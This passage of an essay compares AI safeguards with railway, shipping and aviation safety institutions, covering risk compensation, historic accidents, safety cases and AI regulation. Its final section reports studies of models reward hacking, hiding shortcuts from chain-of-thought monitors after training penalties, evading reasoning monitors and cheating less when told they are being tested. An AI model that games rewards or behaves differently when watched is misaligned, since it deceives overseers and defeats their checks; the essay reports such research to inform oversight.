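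Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one may have a hole nobody has found, not as a substitute for making each barrier strong. OscarD replied that on a limited budget, money spent on one layer can't be spent on another. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on whether a strong layer is available. The shop can set a firm limit on refunds in its payment software, and should do that before buying a third filter. It has no equally firm way to tell whether a customer is lying, so for that it will need several imperfect checks that work in different ways, such as asking the courier whether the parcel came back.

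## Whether added protection leads people to take more risk

A new safeguard can also change how people behave. British railway managers raised this objection in 1861, when the government urged them to adopt block working after a collision in the Clayton Tunnel, near Brighton.

### Clayton Tunnel and the accident figures

On 25 August 1861 three trains left Brighton within seven minutes, although the rules required five minutes between trains. In the tunnel on their route, the company relied on a telegraph between signallers at the two ends. The signal at the south end failed to return to red behind the first train, so the second followed it in. Henry Killick, the signaller at that end, waved a red flag but couldn't tell whether the second driver had seen it. He telegraphed to ask whether the tunnel was clear. The first train had just come out at the north end, so his colleague replied that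 it was. But the second driver had seen the flag, stopped in the tunnel and started to back out. Killick waved the third train in, and it hit the second, killing 23 people.

The railway's directors feared that working by telegraph would "augment rather than diminish the risk of accident", because it would take much of the responsibility away from drivers. *Back to the Future*, a set of University of Warwick lecture slides, attributes the letter expressing this fear to John Chester Craven. Officials had expressed a similar worry about the companies. According to Hansard, a speaker for the Board of Trade, the department that inspected railways, told Parliament in 1856 that government interference would weaken the companies' sense of responsibility.

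The directors had a point, since Killick let the third train in because he trusted a telegraph message. But the alternative was often worse than they implied. According to Hansard, Parliament heard in 1869 that some companies had stopped enforcing a time interval between trains without replacing it with a distance interval. The companies also had little financial reason to be careful. Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading* records an MP's estimate that compensation for injuries cost at most a halfpenny per train mile, while running the train cost at least 30 pence.

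Later accident figures mostly count against the directors' argument about carelessness. In Hansard's *Railway Accidents Resolution*, an MP cites 32 accidents in 1871 and 55 in 1872 that block working would probably have prevented. In July 1873, according to Hansard, another MP said that railways had introduced block working very widely, and that only one passenger in 31 million had died the year before. Adams (1879), in *Notes on Railroad Accidents*, concluded that the argument deserved "no weight".

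The accident figures make it unlikely that block working did more harm than good, but it could still have made some drivers less careful. None of the figures compares drivers on lines with block working to drivers on lines without it, and railways were already getting safer before it spread. Hansard records that 1861 had fewer accidents than all but two of the years since 1851, although the network had grown by about half and passenger numbers had doubled.

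### Risk compensation on the road

Economists and psychologists call this effect risk compensation. A safeguard makes each journey less dangerous, so people drive faster, pay less attention or travel more. The expected harm is

journeys × chance of an accident per journey × harm per accident

Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of an accident on each journey. If the railway responds by running 50% more trains, expected harm still falls by a quarter. If it also runs them faster, so that each accident does 50% more harm, expected harm ends up 12.5% higher than it was without the safeguard (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125). Each journey is still safer than before, so passengers might reasonably approve.

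Some of this is deliberate, as when airspace planners reduce separation to fit in more flights.

Most measurements come from roads. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required safety equipment in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman found that drivers' behaviour had offset virtually all of this benefit. He also found some evidence that the rules had reduced deaths among people in cars but increased them among pedestrians.

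Later research on seat belts doesn't support such a large effect. The US road safety agency estimates that a belt cuts a front-seat car passenger's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and deaths across American states. They found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had assumed, but found no significant evidence that wearing one made people drive more carelessly.

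Drivers seem to compensate more for better brakes. In a Munich trial, a taxi company fitted some of its cars with antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. Over three years, these taxis had about as many accidents as the others. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, recorded sharper cornering and poorer lane-keeping in the taxis with antilock brakes.

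In a much larger American evaluation from 2009, antilock brakes reduced crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. This may be because antilock brakes let panicking drivers keep steering, and some steer off the road, rather than because of risk compensation.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that drivers can feel better brakes and brake later, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. The *Titanic*, often given as an example of overconfidence in bulkheads, is poor evidence for risk compensation because liners routinely kept up their speed near ice in clear weather.

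### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a 2025 article subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", take the worry much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that safeguards may do the same for AI, in four steps:

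1. A safety failure will certainly occur. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safeguards postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, we shouldn't add the safeguards. The argument doesn't apply to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because these don't help anything more dangerous develop. Aircraft maintenance checklists are a borderline case. They may have helped airlines move to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this. They would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions.

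The argument depends heavily on the assumption in its first step that failure is certain. Suppose the harm from an AI failure doubles every year, and a safeguard postpones the failure by three years, making it eight times as bad. If the safeguard also has a chance q of preventing failure altogether, it reduces expected harm only when 8 × (1 − q) is less than 1, so q must be above 87.5%. But if the harm grows by only 10% a year, a three-year delay makes the failure 1.33 times as bad, and any q above about 25% is enough. So even if failure isn't certain, judging the safeguard requires an estimate of how quickly the potential harm is growing.

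Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. Optimists reject the first step of the argument because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas causing damage requires none. Even if AI strengthens both defence and attack, it could be disastrous for attack to get ahead briefly.

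Others would challenge the second step by reducing the damage instead, as a bulkhead does. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug. But they doubt that such measures would work against the worst disasters, and warn that they may make the timing of failure less predictable, which can raise the average harm. If harm doubles every year, a failure in year four does 16 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year two or year six does 34 on average. They concede that some safeguards both prevent failures and reduce the damage from them. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab if she fell.

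The remaining response is that the first failure might teach people how to avoid the next one, or that AI's benefits might outweigh the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same argument applies to every later climb, that institutions may learn too slowly, and that the benefits are very uncertain. The history of British railways gives some support to the point about slow learning, since Parliament didn't make block working compulsory until 1889, 28 years after the Clayton Tunnel crash. But the railways did learn, so each climb was not simply a repeat of the last.

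They also admit that complete certainty about an AI Armageddon would be implausible. That doesn't contradict their first step, since 10,000 deaths would be far short of Armageddon. But their replies to the optimists show only that failure is hard to avoid, not that it is certain.

Two commenters on the forum page for *AI Safety* address the third step of its argument. One points out that the safety measure many people want most is a pause in development, which would stop AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they mention bans on some research as a possible consequence of their argument. The other commenter observes that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to make AI safe. If so, withholding safety measures would not stop them from building more powerful AI.

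Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that preventing small accidents might remove the warnings that would persuade people to ban dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, reply that they doubt it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for such an uncertain goal. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a very large one might come too late, and that there might be no warning at all. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI redesigned its test environment and kept releasing models, which fits the worry that companies could treat a small accident as fixable.

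Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in December 2025 that they don't support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens. This is a much milder position than withholding the chalk.

### Weak rules on one side

A safeguard can also backfire when one firm relies on another to provide it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to share the revenue. The developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds more or leaves the level as it is. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

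In the simplest version, a safer product earns more. If the developer brings safety to β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁, their profits are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, the results are:

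| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.50. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the developer can contribute nothing. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

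A rule on the specialist alone can backfire only if the minimum is below the level the firms would have reached anyway, but high enough that the developer earns more by leaving the work to the specialist. In this example, the minimum would have to be between 0.375 and 0.50. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A stricter rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but it can leave the specialist with no profit.

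Rules on both firms can make everyone better off. In the last row, safety doubles and both profits rise. The firms could not get this result just by promising to contribute, because each would earn more by cutting its own contribution while the other kept its word. A rule binds both of them, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

This result comes from a mathematical model, not from data on real companies. The model assumes that one number can describe safety, that customers pay for safety and that firms obey the rules. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions in which firms could invest in performance as well, and in some of them weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist still backfired. The mechanism is closer to the Brighton directors' complaint than to risk compensation, because one party does less once another has the duty. But the remedy is to give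 both parties a duty rather than to drop the rule.

### What a safeguard permits

The risk from an AI system depends partly on how a company changes its behaviour once it has a safeguard. Suppose a shop's AI agent makes ten wrong refunds a month, each at its £50 limit, so the shop loses £500. The shop adds a filter that stops nine of them, then raises the limit to £1,000. If the remaining wrong refund is at the new limit, the shop now loses £1,000 a month. If the filter stops working and nobody notices, the shop could lose £10,000 a month.

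A shop might use a gate that pays a refund only after the courier confirms the return. If the connection to the courier fails, the gate pays nothing and customers have to wait. This is mostly harmless even if the shop has raised the refund limit, but a higher limit makes a false confirmation more harmful. At Fort Totten, the train was travelling fast because the control system had wrongly registered the track as clear. Even a fail-safe device can allow greater exposure, which is dangerous when the device fails in a way its designers didn't expect.

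Cappelen and colleagues' argument applies best to safeguards that make a more powerful or more widely used system possible. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training on human feedback, a safety technique, has arguably been crucial to making AI useful enough to sell. Anthropic's new filter similarly helped Fable 5 return to the public in July 2026. Neither example shows that the safeguard increased total harm. Showing that would require measuring how much more people used the system because of the safeguard, as researchers have tried to do for brakes and seat belts.

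I expect companies to compensate for added protection more than drivers do, because a company can raise an agent's limit or start a thousand copies in an afternoon. They may also do so without noticing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three technological disasters to warn that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. These historical cases don't show how often such drift happens.

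The shop can reduce the problem by allowing the higher refund limit only while the filter passes a daily test. Each morning it could send the filter some planted wrong refunds, and return the limit to £50 if the filter missed too many or the test didn't run. The test would not show whether the filter catches forgeries unlike the planted ones, so the shop should still set the higher limit at an amount it could afford to lose.

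## Certification, accident investigation and rule-making

A shop that tests its own refund filter every morning can decide to stop. Transport companies have less freedom to stop testing their safeguards, because outsiders check many of them.

Much of the checking happens before use. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. In the United States the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that a system's hazards lie in its surroundings, so a program can only be judged as part of a particular aircraft. Regulators also license people, such as air traffic controllers. Once a vehicle is in service, staff report what goes wrong, investigators examine the worst cases, and governments change the rules. Many of these arrangements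 began after an accident, often when somebody had ignored a warning.

### Armagh, 1889

On 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion train left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with about 940 people in 15 vehicles. The engine stalled about 200 yards from the top of a long climb, according to the Board of Trade inspector's report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*. The railway's chief clerk, who was riding on the engine, decided to take the train on in two parts.

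The carriages had vacuum brakes that worked only while a pipe connected them to the engine, so the brakes came off when the crew detached the rear ten vehicles. Only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels then held those vehicles on the hill. The front part of the train rolled back slightly as it started and nudged them. They ran downhill for a mile and a half into the next train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the first. Of the 78 passengers who had died by the time of the report, 22 were aged 15 or under.

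An automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the Armagh accident. Vacuum holds this type of brake off, so disconnecting the pipe applies it. Block working would have kept the second train at Armagh until the first had cleared the line. According to an MP's question in Hansard, the railway used block working on 23 of its 518 miles.

The company had already been warned in 1878, when the same inspector, General Hutchinson, investigated a collision on its line between two halves of a train that had separated. He told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision. The company's secretary replied that the simple vacuum brake was only an experiment. Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company* records the minister confirming that the company was still using that brake 11 years later. Inspectors had also urged other railways to fit automatic brakes, but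 the Board of Trade could not order any railway to do so.

Parliament gave the Board that power in the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* (Irish Statute Book), dated 30 August, 79 days after the accident. The Board could now order a railway to adopt block working, interlock its points and signals, and fit passenger trains with continuous brakes. The brakes had to come on by themselves whenever their continuous action failed, which made fail-safe design a legal requirement. One MP had objected that officials should not choose the railways' equipment for them. The Act partly met that objection by specifying what a brake must do and leaving the choice of make to the company.

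### The *Titanic* and SOLAS

Before 1912, British rules based the number of lifeboats on a ship's tonnage but set the same minimum for every ship above 10,000 tons. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, met the rules with lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

The rules also let one layer of safety replace another, since a ship with good enough bulkheads could carry fewer additional boats. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* shows that, a year before the sinking, the Board of Trade was asking its advisers whether to excuse some ships from the additional boats altogether. After the disaster, the Inquiry recommended boats for everyone on board, however well the bulkheads divided the ship. That makes sense, because passengers mostly need lifeboats when the bulkheads have failed.

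Lord Mersey's inquiry censured the Board of Trade for letting its lifeboat rules fall out of date (Hansard, 1912). However, *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, concluded that the Board apparently had no power to supervise how builders divided a ship with bulkheads.

Liners sail between countries, so one country's rules were not enough. In January 1914, governments signed the first Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention in London. The First World War kept it from coming into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, published by the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency. New versions followed in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974.

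Any AI treaty would have to keep up with changes in technology, a problem that the 1974 version of the maritime safety treaty solved. Citizendium's *Safety of Life at Sea* explains that governments had found the existing treaty process far too slow. Under the new procedure, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object, so a government that does nothing no longer holds up the rest.

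The IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* also provides a check on lax governments. The country whose flag a ship flies issues its safety certificates, but other countries may inspect the ship in their ports if they have clear grounds to doubt those certificates. A similar rule for AI could let a country inspect a foreign model before companies there use it. This could work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but a downloaded model doesn't have to pass through a checkpoint where the country could inspect it.

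### A mountain in Virginia, 1974

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, which they took to mean they could descend at once. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

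The FAA then changed the rule so that a pilot with an approach clearance must stay at the last height the controller assigned until the aircraft reaches a published part of the route. The crash also led to a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA chose NASA to run the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person responsible reports it promptly.

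A report is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the 17 months between the near-collision over Japan and the Überlingen disaster, ICAO did not settle whether crews should obey TCAS or the controller.

Investigators who are independent of both the airline and the regulator examine serious accidents. legalblog.ie's *Aviation Safety [EU]* explains that in the EU these investigators are not allowed to apportion blame or liability, and their work must be separate from any court case. Independence matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. After the 2025 Washington collision, the NTSB listed the FAA's own helicopter route first among the causes, and a department of the FAA might have found it harder to do that.

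### The safety case

Certification can require a company to explain why its system is safe, as well as to follow design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. The method grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older, rule-based approach said companies could follow every design rule without thinking through the safety of the whole system. The reviewer of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

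Railways use safety cases for signalling. Under the European standard EN 50129, a supplier can write a general case for a product, such as a type of track circuit, but the railway also needs a specific case for the place where it installs the product. A case for a circuit like the one at Fort Totten might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | The circuit misses a train less than once in 100 million hours |
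| Argument | A train's wheels divert the signal, a broken wire stops it, and no stray signal can reach the receiver |
| Evidence | Circuit calculations, and tests at both ends and in the middle |
| Scope | This length of track, these parts, and transmitter power of no more than 30% |

The new part and the 55% power setting at Fort Totten would have put the circuit outside the scope of this safety case, so the railway would have needed new evidence before relying on the circuit. A reviewer might also have asked for evidence that stray signals couldn't reach the receiver. But Metrorail had overlooked track circuit faults in its safety analysis, and it could have left them out of a safety case too.

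Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to do such harm, even if it tries. The evidence includes tests of dangerous abilities and a report by outside testers. The case allows for one year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model. After that year, the developer must write a new case.

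They offer this only as an illustration, and numerically it is far from a railway case. No test of an AI model can establish a risk as low as one in ten million per year. The argument from inability is also becoming harder to make. After the break-ins of July 2026, a developer could hardly claim that its best models are unable to attack real companies. It would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

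There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Critics say they give false assurance because a good one is very difficult to write or review, but practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### Where AI assurance may go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades working on the safety of critical systems and describe themselves as outsiders to AI. They see three main ways AI assurance may fail: it may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or not communicate its claims effectively to the public.

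They compare AI practice with eight steps that engineers follow for a system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe its surroundings, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways sensors fail.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold a set height.
3. Look for hazards, such as an uncommanded dive.
4. Set safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
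6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Bring the argument and evidence together in a safety case.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification in step 7. They trace every accident to step 5, and often to earlier steps as well. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An AI company could likewise prove that its agent never refunds more than the purchase price, but still lose money to forged receipts because nobody had listed them as a hazard.

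AI makes nearly every step harder. Engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model works, which undermines steps 6 and 7. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know where people will use it, which undermines steps 1 to 5. Companies therefore rely on methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but Bloomfield and Rushby say these give very low confidence. They are just as critical of companies that respond to a problem by retraining the same model, which they liken to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

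They would surround the model with simpler, well-tested guards, like the gate in the railway comparison. A second system of a different design would also help, although it is hard to prove by how much. Because a general-purpose model is used in many settings, they suggest working through all eight steps for some representative uses, including ordinary ones, since a minor harm can become intolerable when millions of copies repeat it. They also want safety cases to record every serious doubt until someone has answered it or openly accepted the remaining risk.

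The paper dates from December 2024 and is based on experience rather than experiments. Its finding about aircraft is still a useful warning, because AI companies publish many test results, and tests can only check for hazards that somebody has thought of.

### Two sets of lessons from aviation

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 study by Samar Ansari, rates twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them. It takes three lessons from aviation. Airlines keep safety records for each flight, and AI companies could keep them for each deployment or request. Operators, regulators and investigators should be separate, or companies may suppress reports and regulators may politicise them. Aviation also accepts that some failures will happen and invests heavily in learning from each one. In a summary table, Ansari replaces the lesson about records with the lesson that reporting should be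 separate from liability.

Ansari sees aviation as most useful for incident reporting and does not think it can serve as a template. AI use consists of huge numbers of small transactions, so the rules that require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments fit some of the task better. Monitoring medicines after release is a closer model for tracking what AI systems can do in practice. Most of the twenty mechanisms need a cooperative company, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models.

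In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) focus more on who pays when something goes wrong. They begin with a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner in breach of the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that a court could similarly hold an AI developer to a voluntary government standard that most of the industry ignores.

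Kierans and colleagues draw their lessons from aircraft software, whose developers must document their work so that outsiders can trace and check it. Aviation treats automation as a tool, so a person or company remains responsible for what it does. The strictest rules apply to the most dangerous systems. Kierans and colleagues say that such documentation has helped innovation by making liability more predictable, but they assert this without measuring it. They also say the comparison is limited because an AI model may gain abilities that nobody planned and people may use it in unpredictable ways. A model may also be dangerous while it is still in development, whereas aircraft software can't hurt passengers before the aircraft flies.

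The two papers are in tension. People will report less if a court can use their incident reports against them, but companies that never face liability have less reason to be careful. Aviation keeps lawsuits separate from accident investigations, so victims can sue an airline while investigators look for causes. AI law could do the same, but it would first need a body to investigate AI incidents.

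### AI's institutions in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law (Springlex, 2024). Providers generally have 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two for the worst disruptions of infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider investigates its own incident but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence.

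act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a voluntary code under which developers of the most powerful general-purpose models track, document and report serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to match the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, wherever possible. That would make it easier to compare incidents across borders.

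Outside evaluators came closest to investigating an accident when METR and Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face. But they had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records, so they could work only with what the company let them see.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that three major proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like aircraft certification, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could block a model without an equivalent of aviation's airworthiness code to judge it against. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft,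 would put government evaluators inside AI companies, like surveyors in a shipyard. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, resembles the maritime safety convention SOLAS but is much weaker. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

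| Function in transport | Closest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Certification before use | MONITOR Act | It is not law |
| Power to ground a type of aircraft | All three US proposals | They are not law |
| Inspectors on site | SAFE AI Act | It is still a draft |
| Compulsory incident reports | EU AI Act | A duty to report near-misses |
| Confidential reports from staff | None of these | A trusted body that cannot punish anyone |
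| Independent investigation | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | A legal right to the evidence |
| International convention | Paris Call | Binding rules, and the two leading AI powers |

The lack of an independent accident investigator is probably the most serious gap, and a new regulator would not fill it. If the Commerce Department approved a model that later helped someone shut down a power grid, and then investigated the incident itself, it would have to judge its own approval. None of the three proposals, as Transformer describes them, would create a separate body to investigate.

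### Learning without a disaster

Transport institutions learned from accidents that killed dozens or hundreds of people, and society could still change the rules afterwards. The main objection to copying these institutions is that an AI catastrophe might not allow a second attempt. In that case, accepting some failures and learning from them, as aviation does, would be a terrible policy.

One reply is that smaller events can teach the same lessons. The railway at Armagh learned in 1878 what happens when a train with the wrong brakes separates. The United crew narrowly missed the mountain in Virginia that the TWA flight later hit, and the crews over Japan received contradictory orders before those at Überlingen did. AI has also had warnings, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody.

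In all three transport cases, someone had been warned and the disaster still happened. Even the deaths at Armagh did not make the authorities take every near-miss seriously. A month later, an MP told Parliament that 34 vehicles had broken away from another train on the same railway and run back for several miles. He said they had missed a mail train partly because it was 40 minutes late. According to Hansard, the minister disputed some of the facts and hardly thought the case needed an inquiry.

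A near-miss also has to resemble a possible disaster to be useful in preventing it. Runaway railway carriages roll down a hill in the same way whether or not another train is coming up, so a harmless runaway shows how a fatal one could happen. But a much more capable AI system might fail in a way that no earlier incident has shown.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating harms that society can recover from and harms that it can't. For the first kind, such as wrong refunds, AI companies could learn from failures much as airlines do. For the second, the developer would have to make a convincing safety case in advance, sometimes before training the model, and investigators would have to treat a near-miss as if the worst had happened. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems, however, currently depends on actual harm. If an AI agent got into a power company's controls and left without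 touching anything, the provider might not have to report it.

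## Systems that respond to their safeguards

An inquiry doesn't change how runaway carriages roll down a hill, so what a railway learns from one runaway still applies to the next. A burglar who reads about a new lock, however, may bring different tools. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that engineers often call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against adversaries "security".

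Safety engineering and computer security measure success differently. International guidance defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can often estimate the likelihood from past failures. If a type of valve has stuck three times in 30,000 operations, one in 10,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will stick on the next operation. Computer security usually starts from a policy that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. Past breaches are much less useful for predicting the next one, because an opponent chooses when and where to try. Security engineers therefore ask what the opponent knows, what they can reach and what resources an attack would require.

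A test can also become less informative once the people being tested know about it. A technician can test a track circuit by laying a wire across the rails, and the test is just as good if everybody knows about it. But a speed camera in a well-known spot mostly measures how people drive when they know a camera is there.

### Triton, 2017

Attackers have already targeted industrial safety equipment. Chemical plants have a safety system that is separate from the equipment running the process and shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature passes a limit. At the Saudi petrochemical plant where investigators found the Triton malware, this system used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote, so one broken processor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

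Voting protects well against random faults, but an attacker who can load a new program can load it on all three processors. FireEye, a security firm that investigated, reported in December 2017 that the attackers had gained access to a workstation engineers used to program the controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the "program" position.

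A shutdown in June 2017 looked like an ordinary equipment fault. In August some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their processors and shut the plant down again, which led to the discovery of the attack. FireEye thought the attackers had probably triggered the August shutdown by accident while preparing to cause physical damage. In 2022 the US Justice Department published charges against an employee of a Russian research institute over the attack.

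The fail-safe design worked only because the attackers made a mistake. More careful attackers would have left the controllers running and indicating that all was well, as the track circuit at Fort Totten did. The key switch was the better protection, because nobody can turn a metal key over a network. AI developers could likewise set some limits that only a person at the machine can change.

### When a model changes the reading

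Outsiders carried out the Triton attack, and the chemicals in the plant's pipes had no role in it. An AI model, however, can itself alter what its safeguards observe.

Many safeguards rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that a weaker model reading this text could catch a stronger one reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The paper also warned that training a model against such a monitor could teach it to hide its intentions.

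Google later found an example in its own records. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in open discussion.

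Suppose those signs track the true number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Shortcuts had risen by a quarter and unmentioned ones had quadrupled, but a supervisor who counted only the words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of this awareness. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

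*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. Adding one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But a company that tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence in place would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

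The UK's AI Security Institute has followed such changes across several models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Fixed tests need to be combined with other evidence, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and real use, as well as audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

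### Error, training or strategy

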